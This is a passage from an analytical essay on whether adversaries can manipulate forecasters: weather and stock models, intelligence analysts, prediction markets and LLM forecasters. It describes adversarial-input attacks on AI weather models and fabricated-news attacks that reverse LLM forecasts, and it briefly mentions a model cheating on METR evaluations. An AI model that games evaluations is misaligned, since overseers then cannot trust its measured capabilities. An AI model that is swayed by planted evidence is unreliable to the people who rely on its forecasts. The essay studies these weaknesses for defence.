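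These figures understate how much data the forecaster needs. They treat readings as independent, but a high quarter often follows another high quarter. If the correlation between neighbouring quarters is 0.5, the test needs roughly three times as many readings, or about 160 years of data for a shift of 0.2 standard deviations. They also treat the normal level as known exactly. If the forecaster has to estimate that level from an earlier period of the same length, it needs 17 readings before the change and 17 after it to detect a shift of one standard deviation. If the manipulation began with the first reading, the forecaster has no unmanipulated period for comparison.

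### Why most alarms are false

Even a very good test produces mostly false alarms when manipulation is rare. Suppose 1 record in 200 is false, and a test catches 99% of the false records but wrongly flags 5% of the true ones. In 20,000 records the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False records | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| True records | 995 | 18,905 | 19,900 |

Only 99 of the 1,094 alarms (9%) are correct. A forecaster who deleted every flagged record would lose ten true records for each false one removed. Language models that flag nearly half of genuine news as fabricated would be correct in only about 1% of their alarms at this base rate.

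The test is still useful because an alarm raises the chance that a record is false from 0.5% to 9%, which is enough to justify a phone call to whoever supplied it, though not an accusation. Running a second test on only the flagged records would help further, unless it made the same errors as the first. If it had the same error rates but its errors were unrelated to the first test's, about two thirds of the records that failed both would be false.

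The 99% figure is the least reliable number in the example because developers usually measure it on known kinds of false records, and an adversary has an incentive to use a different kind.

### False weather observations

Studies of weather forecasting show how large the gap between known and new attacks can be. In *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025) attacked GenCast, a Google model trained on historical weather data. GenCast predicts the next state of the atmosphere from the two latest states, each with more than five million values at 65,160 points around the globe. It then uses its own prediction to forecast further ahead.

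Their adversary knows everything about the model, including its parameters, which is realistic at present because developers have published most of the leading weather models. Imgrund and colleagues think secrecy would greatly hinder the attack. An adversary who had to learn by trial and error would need about 500 days for 1,000 attempts, since the model makes a forecast only every 12 hours. Secrecy may offer less protection when the adversary can build a substitute model and practise on that. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues tried this on a small image classifier in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the American research institute RAND. Attacks made with full knowledge of the classifier cut its accuracy from 73% to 8%, and attacks developed on a substitute cut it to 18%.

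Imgrund and colleagues considered an adversary who controls one of the roughly 100 satellites that supply weather data. A satellite in polar orbit passes over every point on the globe about twice a day, so the adversary can alter the model's input everywhere, but only slightly. The changes had to average zero for each variable, and the added noise could not exceed 0.25% of the standard deviation of the background error, which is the typical gap between a short-range forecast and the weather services' final estimate. Observation errors are usually larger than the background error. The paper's abstract describes changing less than 0.1% of the measurements, but the experiments limited the size of the changes, not the number of values changed.

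They chose 100 large towns and cities at random and tried to create extreme weather in the forecast two days ahead. At the maximum noise, the attack raised the forecast on average by:

- 111 km/h for wind speed, sustained over 12 hours
- 24.6°C for temperature
- 221 mm for rainfall over 12 hours.

A forecast counted as extreme if it differed from the seasonal norm by more than a threshold based on the top 1% of historical deviations. On average, the attack reached that threshold with about a third of the permitted noise for wind and temperature, and with less than a fifth for rain.

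The attack could also hide real disasters in forecasts that started from data for two and a half days before each event's peak. It removed Cyclone Amphan, which struck South Asia in 2020, from the rain forecast for the target area, and moved Hurricane Katrina's predicted landfall away from New Orleans. When it hid the European heat wave of 2006, the model predicted 5°C to 10°C around the North Sea. A meteorologist would surely have questioned those temperatures, so a false forecast can look suspicious even when the false data do not.

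Such small changes can have large effects because they all push the result in the same direction. If a forecast adds up a million inputs, and each has a random error of 1 unit, up or down, most of the errors cancel and the total is off by about 1,000. If an adversary makes every error go in the same direction, the total is off by a million, even though each error is still only 1 unit.

### Why the test missed the attack

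Imgrund and colleagues tested whether a defender could detect their attack. They gave the defender an unrealistic advantage by assuming that the ordinary error in the data had a constant variance, which the defender knew exactly. The defender used a chi-square test, which checks whether the spread of the data is larger than expected. The table shows how often the test detected the attack and two older methods, each with just enough noise to create an extreme forecast.

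| Attack | Wind | Temperature | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDM (older) | over 99.99% | 99.92% | over 99.99% |
| DP-Attacker (older) | 95.04% | 45.85% | 95.33% |
| New attack | 3.07% | 2.96% | 0.20% |

The new attack needs much less noise. Because variances add, noise with a tenth of the ordinary standard deviation raises the total variance by only 1%. A test with a 5% false alarm rate and a 90% detection rate would need about 170,000 independent values to detect that increase. The attack added less noise than this, and neighbouring points on a weather map are far from independent, so detecting it would take even more values.

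Imgrund and colleagues conclude that statistical detection is not a viable defence, but their evidence does not support so broad a claim. They tested only one method, which measures the size of the errors but not their alignment, and the attack depends on that alignment. They also report no false-alarm rate. A test of this kind should flag manipulated data at least as often as honest data, so a detection rate of 0.20% implies a false-alarm rate no higher than that. If a defender had accepted a 5% false-alarm rate, the test would have caught at least 5% of the attacks, though catching only 5% would be no better than flagging data at random.

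The attack also altered the finished map of the atmosphere, which a real adversary could not do. Someone who controls a satellite can alter only its raw observations, which weather services combine with many others and with their own previous forecast. Services also update their forecasts continually, so the adversary would have to keep up the deception. The experiment shows that GenCast is extremely sensitive to small coordinated changes, but it does not show that one satellite could produce them.

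### Altered share prices

A detector that learns from examples might notice patterns that a test of spread would miss. *Targeted Manipulation* (Luszczynski, 2025), an undergraduate research project at the University of Toronto, tested such a detector on share prices. The forecasting model used 100 days of prices to predict the next 20. The adversary, who again had full access to the model, could change each daily price by up to 2% of the share's median price. One attack doubled the rise between the first and last days of the forecast, and another doubled the slope of its overall trend.

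Luszczynski then trained a neural network to distinguish altered series from genuine ones. It was right 52% of the time against the first attack and 56% against the second, compared with 50% for guessing. These percentages match 75 and 81 correct answers out of 144, the total for a test that used a genuine and an altered version of each of 72 shares. Scores as high as 81 would not be very unusual from guessing.

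The detection network did much better, with 93% accuracy, against a third attack in which another neural network generated entire price histories. The generated histories closely matched real ones in the spread of their daily returns, but nearly all of them rose steeply and then fell. The detection network used the shape of the histories, so it could detect fakes that a comparison of spreads would probably have missed.

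The detector's failures against the first two attacks are weaker evidence about finance than the weather results are about meteorology. The detector was a single small network, and a daily change of 2% is not small for a share price, since it exceeds the typical daily movement of the one share whose returns Luszczynski reports. Exchanges and many data services publish the same prices, so a forecaster could expose the alteration by comparing two feeds, whereas no one has a second, untouched record of the whole atmosphere.

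### The problem of suspicion

When tests can't settle whether data are false, analysts have to use their judgement, and suspicion can make that judgement worse. Richards Heuer, a CIA officer who studied how analysts reason, explained why in a 1981 article on strategic deception. Analysts who expect deception can always dismiss evidence against their view as planted by the adversary. Since any report might be false, they tend to believe the ones that agree with what they already thought. They may end up more attached to a mistaken opinion than colleagues who never considered deception, and so be easier to deceive.

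Missing evidence can also strengthen a suspicion of deception. Iraq had concealed weapons programmes from United Nations inspectors in the 1990s, so American analysts had good reason to expect concealment again before the 2003 invasion. A presidential commission reported in 2005 that these analysts had explained away the lack of evidence for chemical and biological weapons as Iraqi deception, but Iraq turned out to have no stockpiles.

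By the laws of probability, finding no traces of deception can't make deception more likely if finding traces would also make it more likely. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that a rival is deceiving her, and a search would find traces in 30% of cases of deception and never otherwise. If the search finds nothing, the chance of deception falls to about 15% (0.2 × 0.7 / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8)). The fall is small because a skilled deceiver leaves few traces, and Heuer also warned analysts not to dismiss deception merely because they had seen no sign of it.

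A gap in honest evidence, by contrast, can be a warning, as the missing report from the hundredth army camp was. The analyst has to ask how likely the gap would be if nobody were hiding anything. Inspectors in Iraq would also have found no stockpiles if none existed, so their failure to find any could not show that Iraq was hiding them.

### Independent channels

Deceiving several sources at once is harder than deceiving one, especially if the sources work in different ways. Zhang and colleagues at RAND imagined an army that searches for a hidden weapon with cameras, radar images and intercepted radio signals. A printed pattern that confuses the camera's software would not affect the radar or the radio intercepts. The researchers conclude that using several kinds of sensor would probably defeat an attack designed for one. They considered only attempts to hide something and left decoys for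 later work.

If three channels are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are unrelated, a majority will be wrong about 3% of the time. If they share the same weakness, the majority will still be wrong 10% of the time. The RAND report illustrates this with a 2018 accident in Arizona, in which a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road. Two of the car's three sensor systems failed to identify her correctly, so a majority vote would have failed too. No adversary was involved, but the same unusual sight had confused both systems.

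The number of independent channels is easy to overestimate. Ten newspapers that repeat one agency report are a single channel. The American and Israeli assessments in October 1973 were not fully independent either, because the Americans relied heavily on Israel's judgement.

Weather services can check an AI model's forecasts against their older models, which simulate the physics of the atmosphere. Imgrund and colleagues suggest running an older model whenever the AI model predicts something extreme, but point out that this would miss an attack that hides a hurricane, since the AI model would predict nothing extreme. Running both models every time would cover that case, but would use the computing time that the AI model was meant to save. A disagreement wouldn't prove an attack, because AI models sometimes predict extreme weather earlier and more accurately than the older ones. Both models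 also start from the same observations, so tampering with those could affect both. Changes calculated to mislead one model would probably affect the other less, but Imgrund and colleagues did not test this.

### Verified origin

A digital signature can show that a record came from the holder of a particular key and that nobody has altered it since. It would expose a news story falsely attributed to an agency, or satellite data that an intruder changed during transmission. But it can't show that the record was true when its owner signed it. Most German gearbox numbers were authentic, and a government that wanted to mislead foreign weather services would sign its false observations with its own key.

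Signatures help more with identifying who is responsible. If signed data turn out to be false, suspicion falls on the signer or on someone who obtained the key. If the signer also numbers each record in sequence, users can see when one is missing, which gives some protection against withheld data. Numbering doesn't reveal unwelcome events that the signer never recorded.

A forecaster can go further and accept data only from sources it trusts. For weather, this reduces coverage. Imgrund and colleagues count 49 contributing satellites operated by American agencies, 14 by European ones and 3 by Chinese ones. They recommend relying on trusted sources for military and space operations, even though the forecasts may be less accurate. They also propose delaying the large-scale use of AI weather models until services can fully trust their data. This seems too strict, because a weather service that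 waited would have worse forecasts every day to avoid an attack that nobody has yet shown to work from a single satellite.

### Competing hypotheses

In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), Heuer recommended listing every plausible explanation, including deception, and asking how well each piece of evidence fits each one. Evidence that fits all the explanations equally well doesn't help analysts choose between them, however striking it is. He also advised analysts to state in advance what future events would show that they were wrong.

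Advance predictions matter most for the deception hypothesis, because a vague suspicion of deception can accommodate anything. In 1944 the London analysts could have written down something like this for the V-1:

| Explanation for the surplus of components | What analysts should then see |
|---|---|
| Germany is hoarding finished bombs | Launchings rise sharply within weeks, or aircraft photograph full depots |
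| Germany has forged the component numbers | Numbers on different parts of the same bomb imply different totals |
| Final assembly is held up | Parts pile up at the assembly plants, and launchings stay low |

If launchings had stayed low for two months, the first explanation would have lost much of its support. An analyst could still have defended it by supposing that Germany was saving the bombs for later, but the written prediction would have shown that he had changed the hypothesis.

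There is little evidence that the full method improves judgement. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) compared intelligence analysts who had just learned it with colleagues who used no set method, and the untrained group was slightly more accurate. The task involved no adversary, so the study doesn't show whether the method helps against deception. Writing predictions down takes little time and makes it harder to reinterpret a failure afterwards, so that part still seems worth keeping.

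### Do prediction markets correct manipulation?

Prediction markets have some built-in protection against manipulation, because traders can make money by correcting a false price. Suppose a contract pays $1 if an event happens, and the event has a 60% chance. If a manipulator pushes the price up to 70 cents, anyone who knows the true chance can sell the contract and earn 10 cents on average.

Hanson and Oprea (2009) argue in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* that manipulators can make a market more accurate. Their manipulator wants the price to be close to a target, and the other traders know that he may be present but don't know his target. They adjust for the target they expect on average, so that average doesn't affect prices. Informed traders can profit when his actual target departs unpredictably from it, which gives more people a reason to become informed. The more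 uncertain his target, the more accurate the average price can become.

*Rah Price Manipulators*, a blog post summarising the argument, distinguishes effects before the event from effects after it. Its claim is about the average effect of manipulators whom other traders expect, and it allows that a particular purchase can distort a particular price. A laboratory study, *Can Manipulators Mislead Market Observers?*, gave some traders an incentive to mislead people who used the prices to make forecasts. The traders tried, but the study found no evidence that the forecasts became less accurate.

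Huang and Shoham, in *Price Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, consider a manipulator who wants the price as high as possible and doesn't care about losing money. In their model of a market with one round of trading, his best strategy is to imitate a trader who has received very good news. They propose limiting how far a trade can move the price, which would presumably also slow its response to real news.

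In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) tested whether traders would correct manipulated prices in 817 real markets on Manifold, a website where people bet in a currency that they could then turn into donations to charity. They randomly raised each market's price by 5 percentage points, lowered it by 5 or left it alone. This created a 10-point gap between the average prices of the raised and lowered markets. The gap would have closed if other traders had fully corrected the changes, but it was still 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60.

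They attribute this to traders learning from prices as well as correcting them. Someone who thought an event had a 50% chance may see a price of 55%, suspect that others know more, and raise her own estimate. She then has less reason to bet against the new price. Traders also have limited money and dislike risk, so even those who keep their old estimate won't necessarily bet enough to restore the old price. In a simulation with 11 traders who ignored the price when forming their beliefs, only about 40% of the price change disappeared.

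Some markets resisted better than others:

| Markets | Share of the change undone after a week |
|---|---|
| All | 25% |
| Fewer traders than the median | 17% |
| Median number of traders or more | 33% |
| Question not on Metaculus | 23% |
| Question also on Metaculus | 47% |

Metaculus is another forecasting website, so its estimate gave traders an independent source of information. The comparison is only suggestive, because chance would produce a gap at least this large about 10% of the time if Metaculus made no difference, and the questions that appear on both sites may differ from the rest in other ways.

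The markets were also very small, with 27 traders on average, and Rasooly and Rozzi excluded any market where moving the price by 5 points would have cost more than about $2. A trader has little reason to research a question when he can gain so little. But money alone doesn't seem to explain the result. In a follow-up on 110 markets whose currency could be exchanged for dollars, other traders again undid a substantial part of the change, but the effect of the manipulation remained visible.

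The experiment doesn't refute Hanson and Oprea's model, in which traders know that a manipulator may be present and have time to respond by becoming better informed. Manifold's traders probably did not expect researchers to move prices at random. The experiment also measured whether prices recovered, not whether forecasts became less accurate. If a market's prices are right on average, a random change of 5 percentage points adds only 0.0025 (0.05²) to its expected Brier score, which hardly anyone would notice. The experiment does undermine the common belief that other traders quickly undo a manipulation. That belief rests partly on evidence from busier markets, such as horse-race betting, where the effect of an experimenter's bets disappeared within about 20 minutes.

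Even a complete record of trades may not reveal a trader's motive. *Wishful Thinking, Manipulation, and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Rothschild and Sethi, 2015) examines every transaction in a market on the 2012 American presidential election run by Intrade, a betting exchange. One trader lost millions of dollars backing Mitt Romney. He may have wanted to make Romney's campaign look stronger than it was, or he may have expected Romney to win.

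## Are hard-to-forecast domains easier to manipulate?

Manipulation is sometimes easier when an outcome is hard to forecast. The Intrade trader who lost millions on Mitt Romney could pass for an honest bettor partly because the election was hard to call. But a domain can be hard to forecast for several reasons, which affect an adversary differently, and the few experiments that compare domains give little support to the idea that manipulation works best where forecasting is hardest.

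### The argument for yes

Compare a forecaster who predicts a city's electricity demand for tomorrow with one who predicts whether a distant country will have a civil war within five years. An adversary who wants to mislead the civil war forecaster seems to have four advantages:

- Errors are large, so false data blend in. If demand forecasts are usually within 2%, a report that is 10% off stands out. Reports from a country close to war contradict each other all the time, so one more false report looks normal.
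- Outcomes are few or late, so mistakes persist. The demand forecaster learns the truth every day. The other may act on a mistaken belief for five years.
- The world changes, so anomalies have innocent explanations. A sudden jump in grain purchases could mean that a militia is stocking up, or that the harvest failed.
- Few checks are independent of the adversary. The electricity company has its own meters, but much of what outsiders know about a looming civil war comes from the two sides.

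An adversary with all four advantages could move a forecast further, keep it wrong for longer and run less risk of discovery.

### How much damage is unavoidable

Statisticians have proved that noisy data helps an adversary in at least one sense. In the usual set-up, a forecaster wants to know the mean of honest values that have a standard deviation of *σ*. The adversary replaces a share *ε* of the data with any values it likes, and the forecaster doesn't know which values are false. The adversary can then cause some error however much data the forecaster collects and however good its method is, and that error can be larger when *σ* is larger.

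If the honest values follow a bell curve, the unavoidable error is roughly *σε*. *Efficient Algorithms and Lower Bounds for Robust Linear Regression* (2018) proves a similar limit for fitting a line to contaminated data, "even with infinite sample size". If the forecaster knows only that the variance is below some limit, the unavoidable error is larger, roughly *σ*√*ε*. According to *SoS Certifiability of Subgaussian Distributions and its Algorithmic Applications* (2024), no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. With a standard deviation of 10 and 4% false data, and leaving out the constants, the errors are:

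bell curve: 10 × 0.04 = 0.4

limited variance only: 10 × √0.04 = 2

A simple case shows where the larger figure comes from. Suppose 96% of reports read 0 and 4% read 50. The true mean is 2, with a standard deviation of about 10, if all the reports are honest, but it is 0 if an adversary planted all the 50s. More data of the same kind can't distinguish these cases, so any estimate will be off by at least 1 in one of them. A forecaster who knew that honest reports followed a bell curve could throw out the 50s, and the adversary would have to plant less extreme values, which do less damage.

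Many hard-to-forecast quantities, such as losses in financial crashes or deaths in epidemics, occasionally take extreme values, so a forecaster in these domains can't dismiss a report just because it is extreme.

Both errors double if *σ* doubles, which supports the view that hard-to-forecast domains are easier to manipulate. But the errors remain the same fraction of *σ*, and someone who forecasts a quantity that normally varies by 10 may not care about an error of 0.4. The limits also describe the error that remains after the forecaster has collected unlimited data. With 100 records, chance alone would typically put the average off by about 1. Reducing that to 0.4 takes 625 records, which is more comparable cases than a forecaster of civil wars will ever have.

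A shortage of data also helps the adversary, because fewer false records are needed to corrupt the same share of it. An adversary must plant 2,000 false records to corrupt 4% of a set of 50,000, but only two to corrupt 4% of a set of 50. The Panther estimate was vulnerable because it rested on two captured tanks.

### Late outcomes, innocent explanations and outside checks

Manipulation stops affecting a market's price once the outcome is known. Within 60 days of Rasooly and Rozzi's trades on Manifold, 46 of the 817 markets had closed with a known result, and the trades had no detectable effect on their final prices. In the 771 markets that were still open, 5.9 points remained of the original 10-point gap between markets where the trades had raised the price and markets where they had lowered it.

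A delay in learning the outcome hurts a forecaster only if the forecaster keeps relying on the mistaken belief. A general who bombs a decoy tomorrow wastes the same missile whether he learns the truth next week or in ten years. Other evidence can also arrive long before the outcome. The American estimate of 1956 predicted some 400 Bison bombers by mid-1959, and aerial photographs began to undermine it within months.

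A strange figure is weaker evidence of manipulation in a domain where honest figures often look strange too. Suppose 5% of the monthly figures a forecaster receives are manipulated, and a manipulated figure looks strange 80% of the time. In a stable domain, where only 2% of honest figures look equally strange, a strange figure has a 68% chance of being manipulated. In a turbulent domain, where 20% of honest figures look strange, the chance is 17%, so the forecaster has much less reason to investigate.

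Change can also work against the adversary, because old false data lose their influence when a forecaster relies mainly on recent records. If the forecaster halves the weight of each record every year, a five-year-old forgery counts for about 3% as much as a new one. An adversary who wants a lasting effect has to keep planting false data and risks discovery each time.

The shortage of independent checks is probably the most serious of the four problems, but it has little to do with difficulty:

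| | Outsiders can check the evidence | The adversary controls most of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fairly easy to forecast | Tomorrow's electricity demand | A closed state's missile stock next year |
| Hard to forecast | Next week's share prices | Whether a closed state will attack |

An adversary would find it easier to falsify a state's missile count than share prices, even though the missile count is easier to forecast. A missile stock changes slowly, so this year's number is a good guide to next year's, but outsiders may have only the state's own displays to go on. Next week's share prices can't be reliably predicted, but anyone can check today's prices by comparing several feeds.

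### Noisy evidence and uncertain prior beliefs

A forecaster may make large errors because its evidence is noisy or because it had little prior information. The calculation below separates these two causes. It is an illustration that depends on simple assumptions, not a published result.

A forecaster wants to know how many tanks a rival builds each month. Its belief before it hears anything new follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of *τ*. An informant then reports a number, and the informant's honest errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of *s*. A careful forecaster moves from its earlier estimate towards the report by this fraction of the distance:

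weight = *τ*² / (*τ*² + *s*²)

If *τ* and *s* are both 10, the forecaster goes halfway. If *s* is 40, it goes only 6% of the way.

Now an adversary bribes the informant to exaggerate. Assume the forecaster does not detect an exaggeration of up to one standard deviation of the discrepancies it normally sees. The size of those discrepancies depends on what the forecaster can compare the reports with.

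Suppose it has a trusted reading, such as an accurate count from its own aircraft, that it uses only to check the informant. Honest reports differ from the trusted reading by about *s*, so the adversary can add *s*. The forecast then moves by:

*s* × weight = *sτ*² / (*τ*² + *s*²)

If the forecaster has only its prior belief to compare with, honest reports differ from what it expects by about √(*τ*² + *s*²), because its own belief may be wrong too. The adversary can add that much, and the forecast moves by:

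√(*τ*² + *s*²) × weight = *τ*² / √(*τ*² + *s*²)

With *τ* = 10, the results are:

| Error of the evidence (*s*) | Weight on the report | Forecast moves, with a trusted reading | Forecast moves, with only prior belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 94% | 2.4 | 9.7 |
| 10 | 50% | 5.0 | 7.1 |
| 40 | 6% | 2.4 | 2.4 |

Noisier evidence lets the adversary tell a bigger lie, but a careful forecaster also gives that evidence less weight. If the forecaster can check the evidence against a trusted reading, the adversary does best when the evidence is about as uncertain as the forecaster's prior belief, and worse when it is much more or much less precise. If the forecaster has only the prior belief as a check, more noise always reduces the adversary's influence, although it also makes the forecast less accurate.

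The adversary has more influence in both cases when the prior belief is more uncertain. With *s* fixed at 10, doubling *τ* to 20 raises the movement from 5.0 to 8.0 with a trusted reading, and from 7.1 to 17.9 without one. A forecaster that knows little has to rely on the reports it receives, and can't easily tell when one is implausible.

Some things are hard to forecast because nothing known today helps predict them. No report about a fair coin should move the forecast away from 50%, so an adversary can't mislead a careful forecaster of coin tosses. Forecasters rely on their data most where the data predict well, so a single altered value distorts later forecasts most in a series whose past is a good guide to its future. Two-day weather forecasts are among the most reliable forecasts, yet tiny coordinated changes to the input could add a false storm to one.

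The calculation assumes that the forecaster makes no allowance for an adversary and uses the correct noise level for its evidence. If it overestimates how reliable the evidence is, noise makes it much easier to manipulate. Suppose it has come to treat discrepancies of 40 as normal, but still gives each report the 94% weight that would suit an error of 2.5. A false shift of 40 would then move its forecast by about 38 instead of 2.4.

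### Do language models discount weak evidence?

Many language models seem closer to the forecaster who overrates its evidence. In one set of tests, *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) found no significant difference in the confidence models stated after reliable and unreliable evidence. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) tested a Qwen model and a Llama model on questions they could answer correctly on their own. After reading a passage that supported a wrong answer, the models were right only 8.2% and 12.0% of the time, although their instructions allowed them to use their own knowledge.

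In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) compared the probabilities that models gave to possible answers before and after seeing outside evidence, to measure how much the initial probabilities still counted. In one example, a model must calculate 4 × 28 + 15, which is 127, and a faulty calculator reports 137.

Under Bayes' rule, a model's prior odds should count in full, which Kawada and Kellis express as a weight of 1. In the nine models they measured on arithmetic, the weight was between 0.20 and 0.65. Suppose a model initially assigns 127 a hundred times the probability of 137. With a weight of 0.4, it behaves as if 127 were only about six times as likely (100^0.4 ≈ 6.3), so the calculator's false report can more easily change its answer.

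In the tank calculation, giving the prior a weight of 0.4 has the same effect as widening its standard deviation from 10 to about 16. With a trusted reading and *s* = 10, the adversary could then move the forecast by 7.1 instead of 5.0. A model that underweights its prior is therefore about as easy to manipulate as one that weights its prior correctly but has less information.

A model can work out arithmetic answers for itself, so the weights may be different for forecasts. But Kawada and Kellis found that models often adopted wrong answers that they had rejected when asked to check them. On logic problems, this happened 93% to 100% of the time. Similarly, news forecasters mentioned in their explanations that two fabricated stories conflicted, but ignored the conflict in their forecasts.

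### Politics, economics and sport

Zhang and Stadie compared subjects in their study of fabricated news. When they put one false article in front of a system that searches once, it reversed 88% of opposing forecasts about politics, 83% about economic data and 51% about sport. Sport was also the most resistant when the systems searched for themselves:

| System | Reversals in politics | Reversals in economics | Reversals in sport |
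|---|---|---|---|
| One search, one forecast | 31% | 30% | 16% |
| Rebuilt AIA Forecaster | 63% | 46% | 22% |
| Rebuilt Grok system | 74% | 57% | 26% |

Other studies suggest that sport isn't the easiest of the three domains to forecast, although it should be if difficulty made manipulation easier. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave six models questions from the betting site Polymarket without any news. On questions that closed from the end of June 2025 onwards, five of the six had worse (higher) Brier scores for sport than for politics. Claude Opus 4.1, for example, scored 0.205 on sport and 0.179 on politics. Each model answered at most 64 political questions, so some of these gaps could be chance, and some of the models had training data recent enough to include a few of the outcomes.

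Politics also looks relatively easy to forecast in two earlier studies. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) found that every model it tested did better on politics than on economics. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) found that GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 gave well-calibrated probabilities for politics and geopolitics, meaning events happened about as often as the models predicted. Fabricated news therefore seems to have worked best in one of the easier subjects.

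Share prices better fit the argument that hard-to-forecast domains are easier to manipulate. Zhang and Stadie's forecasters predicted them no better than chance, and a single false article reversed 82% of the forecasts that opposed it, although some of those forecasts would have reversed without it.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of forecasting difficulty, because the subjects differ in other ways. An invented scandal might decide an election, whereas an invented injury to one player usually leaves the result of a match uncertain, so the models may have been right to respond less to the sports stories. A second model checked the strength of each story, but that doesn't make a typical sports story as decisive as a political one.

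The choice of questions also affects how hard a subject appears. For four of the five periods they studied, Zhang and Stadie used only markets priced between 5% and 95%, and limited how many were near either end of that range. This removed the easiest questions from every subject, so the remaining ones are weak evidence of how hard each subject is as a whole.

Reversal rates also depend on how close forecasts start to 50%. A story must multiply the odds by about 1.2 to raise a forecast from 45% to 50%, but by 9 to raise one from 10% to 50%. A subject with many forecasts near 50% will therefore show more reversals, even if the models are equally easy to mislead in every subject.

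The amount of genuine news can matter more than any of this. Prices, for example, are hard to predict, but constant reporting on them makes a false story harder to find. Zhang and Stadie included a few questions about whether a price would be above a certain level on a given date. A false article reversed 88% of opposing forecasts when they supplied it. When the single-search system had to search for itself, it found the article in only 5% of runs, because many genuine price reports in the archive ranked higher.

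Lu and Zhang also found mixed results when they compared questions from different forecasting sites. Before the attack, their basic forecaster was less accurate on Metaculus questions than on Polymarket ones, with Brier scores of 0.275 and 0.242. Yet five false articles flipped 53% of the Metaculus forecasts and 72% of the Polymarket ones. The forecaster was least accurate on questions from a third site, INFER, where the articles flipped 70% of forecasts, but there were only 20 INFER questions. Metaculus questions concern events further in the future and have more detailed rules for deciding the answer, either of which could explain why the articles had less effect on them.

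### Seven days or thirty

Forecasts usually get harder as they look further ahead, so the argument for yes predicts that long-range forecasts will be easier to manipulate. Zhang and Stadie tested this with 37 shares from ForecastBench. They used the same false article for a 7-day forecast and a 30-day one, and found the opposite:

| System, with the article supplied | Reversals at 7 days | Reversals at 30 days |
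|---|---|---|
| One search, three models | 72% | 54% |
| One search, Claude Sonnet 5 | 72% | 48% |
| Rebuilt AIA Forecaster | 53% | 38% |
| Rebuilt Grok system | 95% | 39% |

With so few shares, the figures are uncertain. For the three models in the top row, the 95% interval is 60% to 84% at 7 days and 40% to 67% at 30 days, so the intervals overlap. The fall appears in all four rows, but they use the same shares and articles, so they aren't independent confirmations.

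It is also unclear whether the 30-day questions were harder. They asked only whether the price would rise or fall, and shares tend to rise slowly over time, so a prediction that the price will rise is slightly more likely to be right over a longer period. If a share gains 8% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 30%, the chance that it rises is close to even in both cases, at about 51.5% over 7 days and 53% over 30.

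A simpler explanation is that the false article was less relevant to the longer forecast. News of a large fine is more useful for predicting a share price over the next few days than over the next month, when many other things will also affect it. In terms of the tank calculation, the article is noisier evidence about the 30-day return, so a sensible forecaster would give it less weight, as the models may have done. They may also have predicted larger movements over 30 days, which would take stronger evidence to reverse.

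A false story about a lasting change, such as an invented report that a company had lost its main patent, could affect a 30-day forecast, or even a five-year one, as much as a 7-day forecast.

### Forecasts of AI progress

Governments and companies plan around forecasts of what AI systems will be able to do, and all four premises seem to apply to these forecasts. Measurements have large errors. For example, METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR treated cheating.

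Saturated tests, on which the best systems score close to the maximum, make the measurement problem worse. Analysts who combine many tests into one scale often assume that scores follow an S-shaped curve as ability grows. On the standard version of this curve, going from 98% to 99% takes about 18 times as much extra ability as going from 50% to 51%. One point gained from leaked answers would therefore look like much more progress on a saturated test than on a harder one.

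A careful forecaster would give saturated tests little weight, as it would any noisy evidence. This limits the damage from inflated scores but leaves the forecaster less certain and with fewer good measurements, so it has to rely more on other evidence, such as demonstrations and developers' claims about models that outsiders can't use.

Long-range forecasts about AI also take years to check. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, superforecasters gave AI an average 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached it in July 2025. Until then, anyone relying on the forecasts had no outcome to show that the probabilities were too low. A few such results also can't establish which forecasters to trust about the 2030s.

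Researchers' expectations are uncertain and can change quickly. Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. A similar survey a year earlier put the 50% date at 2060. These surveys are too old to show what researchers expect now, but they show that one year's evidence can move a forecast by 13 years. That evidence may well have been genuine, since ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two surveys.

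The tank calculation suggests how far false evidence could move such beliefs. Suppose a misleading report implies that some AI capability will arrive 10 years earlier than expected, and that reports of this kind have a standard error of 10 years. An analyst whose own estimate has a standard deviation of 3 years should move it by less than a year. An official whose estimate has a standard deviation of 15 years should move it by about 7 years.

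Experts can disagree widely while each is confident in their own forecast, so two experts whose predicted dates are 30 years apart may both be hard to persuade. An official who doesn't know which expert to believe is more vulnerable, because almost any date seems plausible. An adversary might therefore achieve more by misleading people who rely on experts than by misleading the experts themselves.

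Disagreement among traders may also make prediction markets easier to manipulate. Rasooly and Rozzi found in simulations that traders who started with similar beliefs undid more of a false price change than traders whose beliefs differed widely. They suggest this may partly explain why an experimenter's bets on horse races had little lasting effect on the odds. Races happen often, so bettors probably have similar views about the odds. Traders have no comparable record from which to learn the odds of a new AI capability.

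Many of the markets in their field experiment were about AI and how fast it would develop, but the researchers compared markets by size and activity, not by subject. They also excluded questions that would close after 2025 because very long-range markets are less typical of other platforms, though they noted that such markets may be relatively easy to manipulate. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the AI questions on which forecasters are most uncertain.

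Much of the evidence about AI comes from developers, who choose which test results to publish and often don't disclose how much compute they used for training. But outsiders have some independent evidence, including tests whose answers developers haven't seen, companies' audited accounts, and the power supply of data centres. Customers also find out fairly soon whether a released model can do what its developer claimed. A developer can hide a capability for longer, because outsiders can't try an unreleased model.
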